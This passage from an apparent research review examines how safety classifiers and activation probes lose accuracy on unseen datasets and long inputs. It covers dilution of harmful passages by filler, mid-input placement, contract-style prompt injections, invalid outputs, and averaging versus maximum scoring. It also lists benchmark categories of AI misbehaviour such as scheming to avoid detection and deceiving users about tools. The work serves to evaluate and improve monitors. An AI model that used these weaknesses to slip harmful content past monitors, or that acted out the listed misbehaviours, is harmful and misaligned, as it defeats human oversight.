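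Thresholds did not transfer between datasets either, and the best value for a held-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. On BIPIA, a set of emails, code and tables that mostly contain injected instructions, using the default of 0.5 instead of the best value lowered F1 by 17 points. A threshold therefore needs its own test on unseen sources. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes one such evaluation, Gate AI, which fixes a single threshold at a low false-positive rate and uses leave-one-dataset-out testing to check whether that threshold still works.

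Other experiments found drops of similar size. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) tested five probe designs on 29 datasets, and AUC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92 when they held out a dataset. Most of the variation came from which dataset they held out. *Geometry-Lite* (2026) held out each of seven benchmarks in turn on nine models, and pooled AUC for three of its methods was between 0.842 and 0.889.

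*Geometry-Lite* also shows that a random split can lead a developer to choose the wrong method. A simple probe based on the average activations of harmful and harmless texts trailed the strongest methods by 0.043 AUC on familiar benchmarks, but it matched a multi-layer probe with a carefully optimised boundary on unseen ones.

### What causes the gap, and what failed to close it

Fomin tested how recognisable the datasets are by training a classifier to identify which of the 18 each text came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder and 89.1% using raw activations, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active for any one token.

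Being able to recognise the source doesn't prove that the safety probe uses it. Fomin looked for more direct evidence by checking how much each feature's weight depends on a single dataset:

r_j = the lowest value, over all datasets i, of (weight of feature j without D_i) / (weight of feature j with all datasets)

A value near 1 means the feature matters about as much whichever dataset is left out, while a value near 0 means its importance came from one dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama-3.1-8B, 14 (28%) fell to half their weight or less, and Fomin calls these shortcuts. The share on Gemma was 44%. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, a stricter cut-off gave 14% and a looser one gave 56%.

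When Fomin removed the 14 shortcut features, AUC changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests text classifiers in general for shortcuts more directly. It edits a suspected cue out of a text while keeping the meaning, then measures whether the prediction changes. On data about whether one sentence contradicts another, this test confirmed that the language model BERT relied on nine of ten suspected cues, while RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same examples, relied on six. On sentiment data, some cues correlated with the label, but the test found none that the classifier used. Editing Fomin's datasets in this way would better show which shortcuts matter.

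Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma-3-27B.

| Remedy | Change in the overall leave-one-dataset-out result, in points |
|---|---|
| Set the shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |
| Train the classifier so that its internal features do not reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Balance harmful and harmless examples | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Give smaller datasets somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
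| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Give every dataset equal total weight | −1.0 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |

None of these comes close to closing a gap of 8 points or more, although Fomin did not tune them exhaustively. Removing those 16 directions raised accuracy on one set of email attacks by 21.4 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. So the information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies harm, and a developer can't simply delete one and keep the other.

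The size of the gap also depends on which datasets are in the pool. Leave-one-dataset-out testing overstates accuracy when a dataset similar to the held-out one stays in training. When Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. About a tenth of the texts, all of them harmless, appeared in more than one dataset, and Fomin expects that removing these duplicates would widen the gap.

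A new dataset may also be new in only one respect. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) trained a detector of hidden instructions on Enron emails and tested it on other collections, including Hillary Clinton's emails and Wikipedia. On 100-word extracts, AUC stayed at 0.9996 or higher. But the same procedure had inserted instructions into the middle of half the documents, and the rest were harmless, so only the surrounding text was new. Even on Enron emails, the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate was 0.90 for the extracts and 0.94 for full-length documents, and the paper concludes that thresholds must take length into account.

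Fomin's test also uses fixed datasets, so it doesn't measure how well the probes would hold up against attackers who adapt to them. Fomin works at Zenity, a security company, as do Fomin's co-authors on the 29-dataset follow-up. That matters most when the paper compares its probe with other companies' classifiers, though the results don't all favor the probe. At a false-positive rate of 3.0%, the probe caught 60.4% of the prompt injections hidden in outside material, and Llama Guard 3 caught 27.4%. But Llama Guard 3 caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 63.9% for the probe.

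### New kinds of failure

Leave-one-dataset-out testing requires control over the training data. Outsiders can't retrain Qwen3Guard with one of its sources left out, and often can't tell whether a benchmark was among those sources. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own guard models on a deliberately narrow set of 85,164 conversations. Their benchmark, MOOD, tests these models on seven kinds of AI misbehaviour that the training set excludes. To check that these behaviours were absent, they had a language model search samples of the training data for each one. It usually found matches in less than 1% of conversations, and most of these were false positives.

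The threshold was set so that the guard model flagged 1% of familiar harmless conversations. The table gives recall for a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B, first alone and then with two detectors of unusual text. One measures how unlikely the conversation is according to a language model, and the other measures how far the conversation's activations are from those of harmless training conversations.

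| Test set | Guard model | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar harmful conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Replies that try to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery and agreement | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming to avoid detection | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Deceiving the user about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
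| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Feng and colleagues report an average recall of 38.8% for the guard model and 45.7% with the detectors, but these averages include the familiar conversations. For the seven new sets alone, the averages are 31.3% and 39.2%.

This is a harsher test than a new dataset of familiar harms. Nothing in the training labels marked insecure code as harmful, so the guard model's recall of zero there is not very surprising. The results suggest how a guard model performs when a model misbehaves in a way its developers did not foresee, and they probably understate how well it handles a familiar harm in a new style.

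The detectors of unusual text also raise false alarms, since unusual text is often harmless. When Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the guard model flagged none of them on its own but 97.8% with both detectors added. Most of these false alarms came from the detector that reads activations. With that detector alone, adding 20 Swahili examples to its reference data cut the false alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6%.

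Training on more varied data helps in some cases. Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, found that combining hate-speech datasets made detectors more robust, even when the total amount of data stayed the same. Feng and colleagues found less consistent gains. They trained several guard models, each with one extra kind of failure, and counted how many examples of another kind at least one of these models caught. A single model trained on all the kinds except the one under test did much better than this group on hidden tool use and scheming, but about the same on most of the others. The two studies may differ because the hate-speech datasets all concern one kind of harm.

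### Public prompts and newly written ones

Outsiders can also test a finished guard model on prompts that did not exist when its developers trained it. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public datasets with accuracy on 145 written for the study. All nine guard models compared did worse on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points. The eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard dropped the most, from 91.0% to 33.8%. A version of IBM's Granite Guardian dropped the least, but it was right on only 56.2% of the public prompts.

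Some of these gaps arise because the public and new sets have different shares of harmful prompts. Young counts 800 of the 1,300 public prompts as harmful, compared with 135 of the 145 new ones. A classifier that rarely flags anything will therefore have much higher accuracy on the public set. Young also gives each model's accuracy on all 935 harmful prompts, which is enough to estimate recall on harmful prompts for each set. The ranges reflect uncertainty about how many of the ten new harmless prompts each model got right.

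| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The different mix of harmful and harmless prompts in the two sets explains almost all of Llama Guard 3's apparent 26-point drop, because the model misses most harmful prompts in both sets. The mix does not explain Qwen3Guard's drop, which is real.

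Qwen3Guard's gap may come from training on some of the public prompts, or on very similar ones, but Young says the data can't prove this. The new prompts were also meant to be difficult, so they differ from the public ones in more than their date. There are only 145 of them, so the margin of error is about 8 points either way, which is larger than Granite Guardian's gap but far smaller than Qwen3Guard's.

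## How detection falls as inputs grow longer

Length is one of the few differences between benchmarks and live traffic that testers can vary separately from the others. They can do this by adding harmless text around a passage whose label they already know. Chen and colleagues did this with passages from public benchmarks. On average, the guard models they tested caught about three quarters of the harmful passages in 256-word inputs, but only a quarter in 32,768-word inputs.

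### A short passage inside Wikipedia text

The harmless filler text used to lengthen the inputs came from 500,000 English Wikipedia articles. Chen and colleagues cut the articles into chunks of up to 2,048 characters and ran a set of guard models on each chunk, once as a prompt and once as a reply. They discarded any chunk that at least one model flagged.

They used eight target lengths, doubling from 256 words to 32,768, and five positions for the passage: the very start of the input, a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and the very end. For a passage of n words, a target length of L words and a position p between 0 and 1, the amounts of filler are

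words before the passage = (L − n) × p, rounded down

words after the passage = L − n − words before

Dilution is the fall in a passage's share of the input as the input grows longer. A 65-word prompt, the average length in HarmBench, makes up about 25% of a 256-word input but only 0.2% of a 32,768-word one.

Each length had 2,200 harmful inputs and 1,600 harmless ones. Every passage appeared twice, once among random chunks and once among chunks on related topics. The table shows eight of the 15 sets of results.

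| Guard model | Harmful recall, 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | False-positive rate, 256 words | False-positive rate, 32,768 words | Invalid output, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% | 18.9% | 20.1% | 6.5% |
| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% | 32.8% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), strict mode | 87.9% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 62.8% | 33.5% | 15.3% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
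| Qwen3Guard (8B), loose mode | 56.5% | 44.5% | 39.3% | 31.1% | 10.3% | 3.6% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| NemotronGuard V2 | 64.4% | 47.3% | 17.1% | 21.7% | 25.1% | 7.9% | 15.0% | 7.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 14.5% | 7.9% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 16.3% | 43.1% | 39.7% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 41.5% | 21.6% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

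A guard model's score on short inputs is a poor guide to its score on long ones. The scores of WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard are less than three points apart at 256 words but 68 points apart at 4,096. PolyGuard, a multilingual guard model, keeps most of its recall up to 4,096 words, but it wrongly flags a third of the harmless inputs at the shortest length.

It isn't clear why gpt-oss-safeguard holds up so well. It writes out its reasoning before the verdict, but so do GuardReasoner and NemotronReasoning, which lost 43.9 and 62.7 points of recall. It is also the largest model in the test, but one model is not enough to show that size helps.

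Recall fell by an average of 50.1 percentage points across all 15 sets of results. The sets cover 13 models, because two versions of Qwen3Guard each appear in both strict and loose mode. If each model is counted once, with Qwen3Guard in strict mode, the average fall is 50.9 points, from 76.0% to 25.1%.

Chen and colleagues' description of the decline as monotonic holds for average recall, which never rises as inputs get longer, but not for every model. NemotronGuard V2 catches more at 32,768 words than at 4,096, and NemotronGuard V3 and Llama Guard 4 also recover slightly at the greatest length, by 2.8 and 0.3 points.

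Accuracy on harmless inputs changed much less. According to the paper's text, the share that guard models correctly passed fell by an average of 1.3 points, but the figures in its main table show an average rise of 1.3 points. The false-positive rate fell in 11 of the 15 sets of results, and the other four came from the models with the most invalid outputs.

So longer inputs mostly push verdicts towards "safe". Results from Qwen3Guard's two modes suggest that it also gets worse at telling harmful inputs from harmless ones. In loose mode at 256 words, it catches 56.5% of harmful inputs and wrongly flags 3.6% of harmless ones. In strict mode at 32,768 words, it catches fewer harmful inputs (33.5%) and wrongly flags more harmless ones (4.8%). A uniform fall in scores, which an operator could offset by lowering the threshold, could not produce both changes.

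The false-positive rates on long inputs may also be too low. Chen and colleagues used only filler text that a set of guard models had already judged safe, and they drew that set from the models they were testing. A real contract or medical report hasn't been screened this way, so it may set off more false alarms.

### Separating dilution from length

Adding filler makes the input longer and makes the harmful passage a smaller part of it. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues built 8,800 inputs, each filled entirely with copies of a harmful passage, so that length increases without diluting the harmful content.

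| Input | Harmful recall, 256 words | Harmful recall, 32,768 words | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of the passage, surrounded by filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 |
| Copies of the passage, no filler | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 |

If the two effects add up, length accounts for about 18 points of the fall and dilution for the other 33. This split is rough, partly because a 32,768-word input can hold hundreds of copies of the passage. Each copy gives the classifier another chance to detect it, so the control may understate the effect of length. Such heavy repetition is also unusual, and it could make a guard model either less or more likely to flag the input. Chen and colleagues repeated only harmful passages, so we can't tell from their control whether guard models would also flag a harmless passage repeated hundreds of times.

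A different kind of experiment also points to dilution. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave numbered lists of sentences to three general language models (Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, each with seven or eight billion parameters) and asked for the numbers of the harmful sentences. The sentences came from datasets of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments, and most lists had between 600 and 6,000 tokens.

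Ghorbanpour and Fraser varied the harmful share of the list from 5% to 50% while keeping its length the same. Recall rose with the harmful share at every length, so length can't explain the rise. However, a list with more harmful sentences also gives the model more examples to compare. When they kept the number of harmful sentences the same and added harmless ones, both recall and precision fell. Length may have contributed to this drop, because the added sentences made the list longer and recall tended to fall as lists grew.

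The models usually listed about the right number of sentences, but often the wrong ones. When given one sentence at a time, they flagged far more. Llama 3 flagged 71% of the sentences in the hate-speech dataset, although only 38% were hate speech. As in the tests with Wikipedia filler, more surrounding text made the models less likely to flag a sentence.

Listing every harmful sentence in an input is harder than giving one verdict on the whole input. A model that finds three of ten has a recall of 30%, but that is enough for an operator who only wants to know whether the input contains anything harmful.

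### From attention to verdict

Chen and colleagues studied the internal workings of six of the guard models to find out why they missed the passages: Llama Guard 3, NemotronGuard V2 and V3, PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard. They began with attention, which a language model uses to draw on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head gives every available token a weight. A head's weights add up to 1.

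The token that matters most here is the last one in the input, where the guard model computes its verdict. If a_j is a head's raw score for token j, the share of its attention that goes to the harmful passage is

passage share = (sum of exp(a_j) over the passage) / (sum of exp(a_j) over the whole input)

Each filler token increases only the denominator of this fraction. Suppose the sums are 1,000 for the passage and 3,000 for the guard model's instructions, and each filler token adds 1. The passage gets 1,000 / 4,300, or 23%, of the attention with 300 filler tokens, but only 1,000 / 44,000, or 2.3%, with 40,000.

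In the six guard models, the average share of attention on the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 from the shortest inputs to the longest. A fixed-length passage's share of the words falls by a factor of 128 over the same range. The passage therefore gets far more attention than its size alone would suggest, but its share still shrinks as filler is added.

A guard model answers "unsafe" only when its logit for "unsafe" is higher than its logit for "safe". The average margin between the two on harmful inputs shrank in all six models. In several of them, much of the distribution fell below zero, so the models missed harmful inputs they had previously caught.

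With repeated passages and no filler, the share of attention on harmful text was higher at 32,768 words than at 256, and most models' margins stayed level or rose slightly. This supports the explanation that dilution causes the shrinking margins. It also suggests that the 17.9-point fall in the control has some other cause, such as invalid outputs or inputs that exceed a model's limit.

Attention, margin and recall also rise and fall together across the 48 combinations of model and length. After Chen and colleagues adjusted for length, the correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall. They present this as consistent with their explanation but not as proof of causation. The 48 points come from only six models, and differences between those models that persist across lengths could produce some of the correlation.

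Interventions give more direct evidence. On inputs of 8,192 words or more, Chen and colleagues blocked the models' attention to some of the text:

| Text the guard model could attend to, besides its instructions | Share of harmful inputs flagged |
|---|---|
| The whole input | 47.8% |
| Only the harmful passage | 70.2% |
| An equal amount of random filler | 24.0% |

Hiding the filler recovered more than 22 points, so the filler was clearly interfering with detection. The last row is puzzling because the guard models still flagged nearly a quarter of the inputs when the harmful passage was hidden and only screened Wikipedia filler remained. Blocking attention may itself disrupt the models and cause some "unsafe" verdicts, in which case the 70.2% includes some inputs that the models flagged for the wrong reason.

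The other intervention changed individual attention heads. Chen and colleagues ranked each model's heads by how much more attention each head gave to a passage token than to a filler token, and by how consistent this difference was across lengths. The top 5% lie mostly between 40% and 70% of the way through the model's layers. Multiplying these heads' attention to the harmful passage by 2, 4 and 8 raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads lowered recall by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

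So these heads help the model find harmful text, but even an eightfold boost recovers only a small part of the detection lost to dilution. The boost also requires knowing where the harmful passage is, and an operator doesn't know that. The paper's practical remedies avoid this problem by splitting the input into chunks or sharpening these heads' attention across the whole input.

These heads seem to be present before safety training. Chen and colleagues compared each guard model with the general model it was built from and found that the heads ranked in much the same order in both. But in the guard models, the leading heads accounted for a larger share of the attention to the harmful passage, by 7.9 to 19.9 percentage points at the greatest length. This suggests that fine-tuning strengthens an existing ability to pick out relevant text.

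### Position and the surrounding text

Safety classifiers are most likely to miss harmful passages in the middle of a long prompt. Chen and colleagues compared recall at the two ends of the input with recall at the three positions between them.

| Text to classify | Advantage of the ends at 256 words | Advantage of the ends at 16,384 words |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 6.7 points | 30.9 points |
| Reply | 0.1 points | 17.9 points |

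In prompts, guard models detect harmful passages well at both the start and the end. In replies, they detect them best at the start, at every length, and about equally well in the middle and at the end. Chen and colleagues suggest that guard models check both ends of a user's message for instructions, but classify a reply mainly by its opening.

The effect of position varies widely between classifiers. At 8,192 and 16,384 words, NemotronReasoning's detection rate is 44 points higher when the harmful text is at the start or end of the input than when it is in the middle. The gap is about 38 points for GuardReasoner and YuFeng-XGuard. It is small for gpt-oss-safeguard and PolyGuard, which detect harmful text fairly well in any position, and for WildGuard and ShieldGemma, which miss nearly all of it.

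Ghorbanpour and Fraser found a different pattern in lists of 1,500 tokens in which a quarter of the text was harmful. The models they tested did best when the harmful sentences were in the first third and worst when they were in the last, although Mistral did slightly better with the middle third on two of the three datasets. The last third may have been hardest because the models had to write the numbers of the harmful sentences in ascending order, so a model that stopped too early would miss those near the end.

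A test that puts every harmful passage in the same place can therefore make a classifier look much better or worse than it is. For example, a developer who always adds the filler before the prompt would miss most of the losses in detection that occur when the prompt is in the middle.

The topic of the filler has a smaller effect. Recall was 1.7 to 4.5 points higher, depending on length, when the filler was on a related topic than when it consisted of unrelated articles. The effect was two to three times as large for replies as for prompts, and gpt-oss-safeguard was the only exception. Chen and colleagues call this priming, meaning that text on a risky subject keeps the model sensitive to risk. But they report the effect only for harmful passages, so related filler may simply make guard models more likely to flag any passage, including harmless ones.

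They also replaced the English Wikipedia text with real chatbot conversations, computer code and Chinese Wikipedia articles. The table gives the average recall of the six guard models from the attention experiments.

| Filler | 256 words | 512 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 68.7% | 59.3% | 44.0% | 30.3% | 27.3% |
| Code | 83.7% | 77.0% | 66.0% | 57.0% | 49.0% |
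| Chinese Wikipedia | 71.7% | 63.7% | 51.0% | 44.3% | 38.7% |

Recall falls steadily with all three, so the problem is not limited to encyclopedia articles in English. It drops by 33 to 41 points, compared with about 50 for the same six models in the main test. Each figure is based on only 50 harmful passages, so small differences mean little.

The gap between code and conversations is 15 points at 256 words and about 22 at 32,768, too large to dismiss in this way, since the harmful passages are the same. One plausible reason is that a request in plain language stands out from code but blends in with other people's messages. If so, the good result of Kramár and colleagues' probe on requests buried in code may not carry over to long chats.

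### Invalid outputs and context windows

Some guard models often fail to give a readable verdict when the input is long. At 32,768 words, 36.0% of NemotronGuard V3's replies were invalid, and WildGuard's share was slightly higher. All models other than NemotronGuard V2, NemotronGuard V3, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard stayed below 0.3%.

Chen and colleagues counted every invalid output as an error, either a miss on a harmful input or a false alarm on a harmless one. This explains how WildGuard can have a false-positive rate of 43.1% at a length where it detects almost no harmful inputs. If its invalid outputs were spread evenly over harmful and harmless inputs, it called only about 3% of the harmless ones unsafe.

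On the same assumption, an operator who blocked every input that produced an invalid output would stop about 40% of the harmful inputs and 43% of the harmless ones, which is no better than blocking at random. An operator who let all those inputs through would stop 0.1% of the harmful inputs.

Invalid outputs can have causes other than length. Chen and colleagues also tested YuFeng-XGuard on many-shot jailbreaks, and 88.1% of its outputs were invalid, compared with 0.2% with Wikipedia filler at 32,768 words. They think the model was following the pattern of the examples in the prompt instead of giving a verdict.

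Some of the longest inputs may also have been too long for the models to read in full. Every language model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can process at once. Chen and colleagues' longest inputs have about 44,000 tokens. vLLM's *Qwen3Guard Gen 8B*, a guide to running that guard model, sets the limit at 32,768 tokens. Ghorbanpour and Fraser give windows of about the same size for instruction-tuned models from the families that WildGuard and PolyGuard are built on.

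The paper does not specify what happened to inputs longer than a classifier's context window. The results are consistent with the software cutting off the end, which would have removed any harmful passage there. When the passage was at the very end, average recall fell from 55.5% at 16,384 words to 31.3% at 32,768, much more than at the other positions. Over this last doubling, recall fell by 24 points for PolyGuard and 29 points for Qwen3Guard in strict mode. Invalid outputs could explain some of the drop in the average, but not the drops for these two models, which produced none.

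Even so, a limit of 32,768 tokens can't explain most of the decline. An input of 16,384 words has about 22,000 tokens, which is within the limit, yet by that length the average recall of the 13 models had already fallen from 76.0% to 32.6%. That is 43 points of the total 51-point decline. WildGuard also collapsed at 4,096 words, well inside its context window. ShieldGemma is harder to judge because it flagged nothing from 16,384 words on, which looks more like a hard limit than a gradual loss.

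### Real documents and naturally long prompts

Wikipedia filler lets researchers control length exactly, but few people hide a question about weapons among unrelated articles. In real long inputs, the harmful part is usually related to the rest, and it may run through the whole text. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mostly synthetic and call for data from real interactions.

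Two studies from November 2026 come closer to such data. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, used prompts from the Aegis 2.0 benchmark that were already long. The classifier, kNNGuard, reads activations like a probe but needs no training. It stores the activations of 50 harmless and 50 harmful example prompts, finds the 13 examples closest to a new prompt, and computes a score from their labels. Its AUC fell sharply with length on both of the models it monitored:

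| Monitored model | Up to 256 tokens | 257 to 1,000 tokens | More than 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.777 | 0.736 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.706 | 0.628 | 0.521 |

The ability to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones declined as prompts grew longer. On the longest prompts, the Gemma version did little better than chance.

Ronchetti also scored the first, middle and last 256 tokens of the long prompts separately, using a small model that turns text into a vector representing its meaning. All three parts gave an AUC between 0.81 and 0.88, so signs of harm were present throughout, and harmless padding does not explain the drop in detection here.

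Detection fell partly because the stored examples were all short. A model's activations at the last token change with the length of the preceding text, so long prompts did not closely resemble either the harmful or the harmless examples. When Ronchetti compared long prompts with long examples instead, average AUC rose from 0.554 to 0.722, close to the 0.742 for short prompts. Some of that gain may have come from other similarities, such as a shared style among the long prompts in Aegis 2.0. Reading the activations at several points in the prompt raised AUC further, which Ronchetti interprets as a sign that dilution also contributed.

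A classifier built from short examples can fail on long text even when the whole text is harmful. This problem differs from dilution and may be easier to fix, since a developer can add long examples. It may also contribute to the lower detection that guard models showed when the same harmful passage filled the whole input.

The other study, *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026), found dilution in real documents at much shorter lengths. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob tested 11 small classifiers that detect prompt injections. They wrote instructions meant to mislead an AI system that reviews contracts, such as an order to leave something out of its answer. They scored each instruction alone and then inside real contracts, which most of the classifiers read in 512-token pieces.

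The table covers four instructions written like ordinary prompt injections. The last column includes only instructions that the classifier flagged on their own and contracts that it did not flag before the insertion.

| Classifier | Instructions flagged alone | Flagged inside a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 2 of 4 | 90% |
| Prompt Guard 1 (86M) | 3 of 4 | 67% |
| PIGuard | 4 of 4 | 54% |
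| ProtectAI v1 | 3 of 4 | 2% |

ProtectAI v1 could recognise most of these instructions on their own, but it missed them when they were surrounded by a few hundred tokens of contract text. Prompt Guard 2's detection rate fell only slightly. When Heimann and colleagues wrote the instructions in the style of a contract, most of the classifiers missed most of them even without surrounding text, so dilution was not the main problem there. Testers need to measure detection both with and without surrounding text to tell whether a classifier fails because of dilution or because it doesn't recognise the instruction.

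Prompt injections are attacks, and these classifiers are much smaller than the guard models in the Wikipedia test, so the percentages do not apply to other kinds of harm. The study also shows that longer inputs can raise or lower the false-positive rate. Heimann and colleagues scored increasingly long extracts of unaltered contract text, starting from two tokens. Two classifiers, deepset and DistilBERT, flagged nearly every extract once it reached 16 to 24 tokens. Prompt Guard 1 flagged many short extracts, but its false-positive rate dropped by 37.3 points between 64 and 96 tokens.

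### A good result on long inputs

One guard model appears to have largely avoided the problem. *AprielGuard* reports an F1 of 97% on long inputs that ServiceNow's researchers built themselves, with a recall of 96% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The set has 282 items, about half of them harmful:

| Length in tokens | Items |
|---|---|
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 164 |
| 16,000 to 24,000 | 39 |
| 24,000 to 32,000 | 79 |

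The researchers inserted harmful statements, manipulative arguments or hidden instructions into harmless incident reports, long conversations and collections of retrieved documents. They placed the insertions at various points, such as a case description, a metadata field or a comment thread, and tried to keep the whole text coherent. In this respect, the resulting texts are more realistic than passages surrounded by random Wikipedia articles.

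Training on inputs of similar length may well have helped AprielGuard score highly. But *AprielGuard* doesn't report results for other guard models on these items, for each range of lengths separately, or for the same harmful text without the surrounding document. The high score could therefore mean that AprielGuard detects harmful text well even in long inputs, or that the inserted text was easy to spot. The same team generated both the training data and the test items, so the two may be similar in style.

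The set is also small, with about 141 harmful items. A recall of 96% therefore means roughly six misses, and the true recall on such items could plausibly be from 91% to 98%. When AprielGuard wrote out its reasoning before the verdict, recall fell to 78%, or about 31 misses, and F1 fell to 88%. An operator who turned on reasoning to get explanations would lose much of the advantage on long inputs.

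The Wikipedia test did not include AprielGuard. Chen and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could run AprielGuard on the same inputs and compare it with gpt-oss-safeguard and PolyGuard.

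## Combining scores across a long input: averages, maxima and chunks

AprielGuard can process 32,000 tokens in a single pass and return one verdict. Many other classifiers score each token or chunk of a long input, and the developer chooses a rule for combining the scores. That rule largely determines which errors become more common as inputs get longer. Averaging the scores tends to miss a short harmful passage in a long input. Taking the maximum catches the passage, but it also gives harmless text more chances to trigger a false alarm.

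### How averages and maxima fail

Suppose a probe gives every harmful token a score of 6 and every other token a score of −1, and flags an input if the combined score is above 0. If an input of n tokens contains a harmful passage of 50 tokens, the average score is

average = (50 × 6 − (n − 50)) / n = (350 − n) / n

| Input length in tokens | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 350 | 0 | 6 |
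| 1,000 | −0.65 | 6 |
| 10,000 | −0.965 | 6 |

The average turns negative once the input exceeds 350 tokens, although the harmful passage hasn't changed. Lowering the threshold would help only a little. An entirely harmless input averages −1, so at 10,000 tokens the harmful input scores 0.035 higher, and ordinary differences between documents are probably larger than that.

The maximum stays at 6, but it has the opposite weakness. If each of N harmless chunks has an independent chance p of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

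1 − (1 − p)^N

If a classifier has a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each chunk, an input of 256 chunks has about a 23% chance of a false alarm. To keep that chance at 1%, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one chunk in 25,000.

Chunks of the same document are not independent, because they share an author, a subject and a format. A classifier that mistakes one page of a security manual for an attack will probably make the same mistake on the next page. Suppose it flags 0.1% of harmless chunks, and every document has 256 chunks. It could then flag anywhere from 0.1% of documents, if the flagged chunks fill whole documents, to 25.6%, if each flagged chunk is in a different document. Developers therefore can't calculate the false-positive rate for documents from the rate for chunks, and have to measure it on whole documents.

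Heimann and colleagues tested 11 prompt-injection classifiers on contracts split into chunks, counting a contract as flagged if any chunk scored above 0.5. On 510 unaltered public contracts, the classifiers' false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. For some classifiers, differences between contracts accounted for up to 97% of the variation in scores, so the instructions that the researchers had inserted explained little of it. Taking the maximum may be partly responsible, since an inserted instruction changes a contract's score only if its chunk outscores every other chunk.

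The number of chunks can also distort comparisons between datasets. The public contracts and a private collection of 683 both had a median of 13 chunks, but the public contracts had a mean of 21.0 and the private ones 14.7, and the longest private contract had 358. If each chunk had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a 13-chunk contract would have a 1.3% chance of at least one, and the longest contract about 30%. Companies that write long contracts would face more false alarms even if their contracts were no riskier.

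Classifiers that check a reply while the model is still writing have a similar problem, because each new check is another chance to cross the threshold. *TRACE* (2026) compared two such detectors on harmless replies of different lengths. On S-Eval data, most false positives for both detectors came from the longest fifth of replies.

### Google DeepMind's comparison of probes

In a January 2026 study, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested several of these rules on very long inputs. Their probes read activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In the formulas below, x_j is the activation at token j, and y_j is the same activation after a small neural network has processed it. The probe learns the weights w, q and v in training. Every probe except the mean probe has several heads, each with its own weights, and adds up their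 results.

| Probe | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Mean | (1/n) × Σ_j (w · x_j) |
| Attention, for each head | Σ_j exp(q · y_j)(v · y_j) / Σ_j exp(q · y_j) |
| Maximum, for each head | the highest v · y_j over all tokens |
| Rolling window, for each head | the highest attention-weighted average over any ten tokens in a row |

An attention probe can give harmful tokens more weight than harmless ones, which delays dilution but doesn't prevent it. If each harmful token in the worked example gets k times the weight of a harmless one, the average turns negative beyond 300k + 50 tokens. With k at 100, that happens at about 30,000 tokens. Keeping the average positive over 900,000 tokens would require a k of about 3,000.

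A rolling window is a compromise between an average and a maximum. Suppose one harmless token scores 6 by accident and its neighbours each score −1. Taking the maximum token score would flag the input. With equal weights, a ten-token window containing that token averages (6 − 9) / 10 = −0.3, so the stray score doesn't trigger a flag. A 50-token harmful passage whose tokens each score 6 still fills at least one window, which then averages 6. The method would miss harmful tokens scattered one by one through the text.

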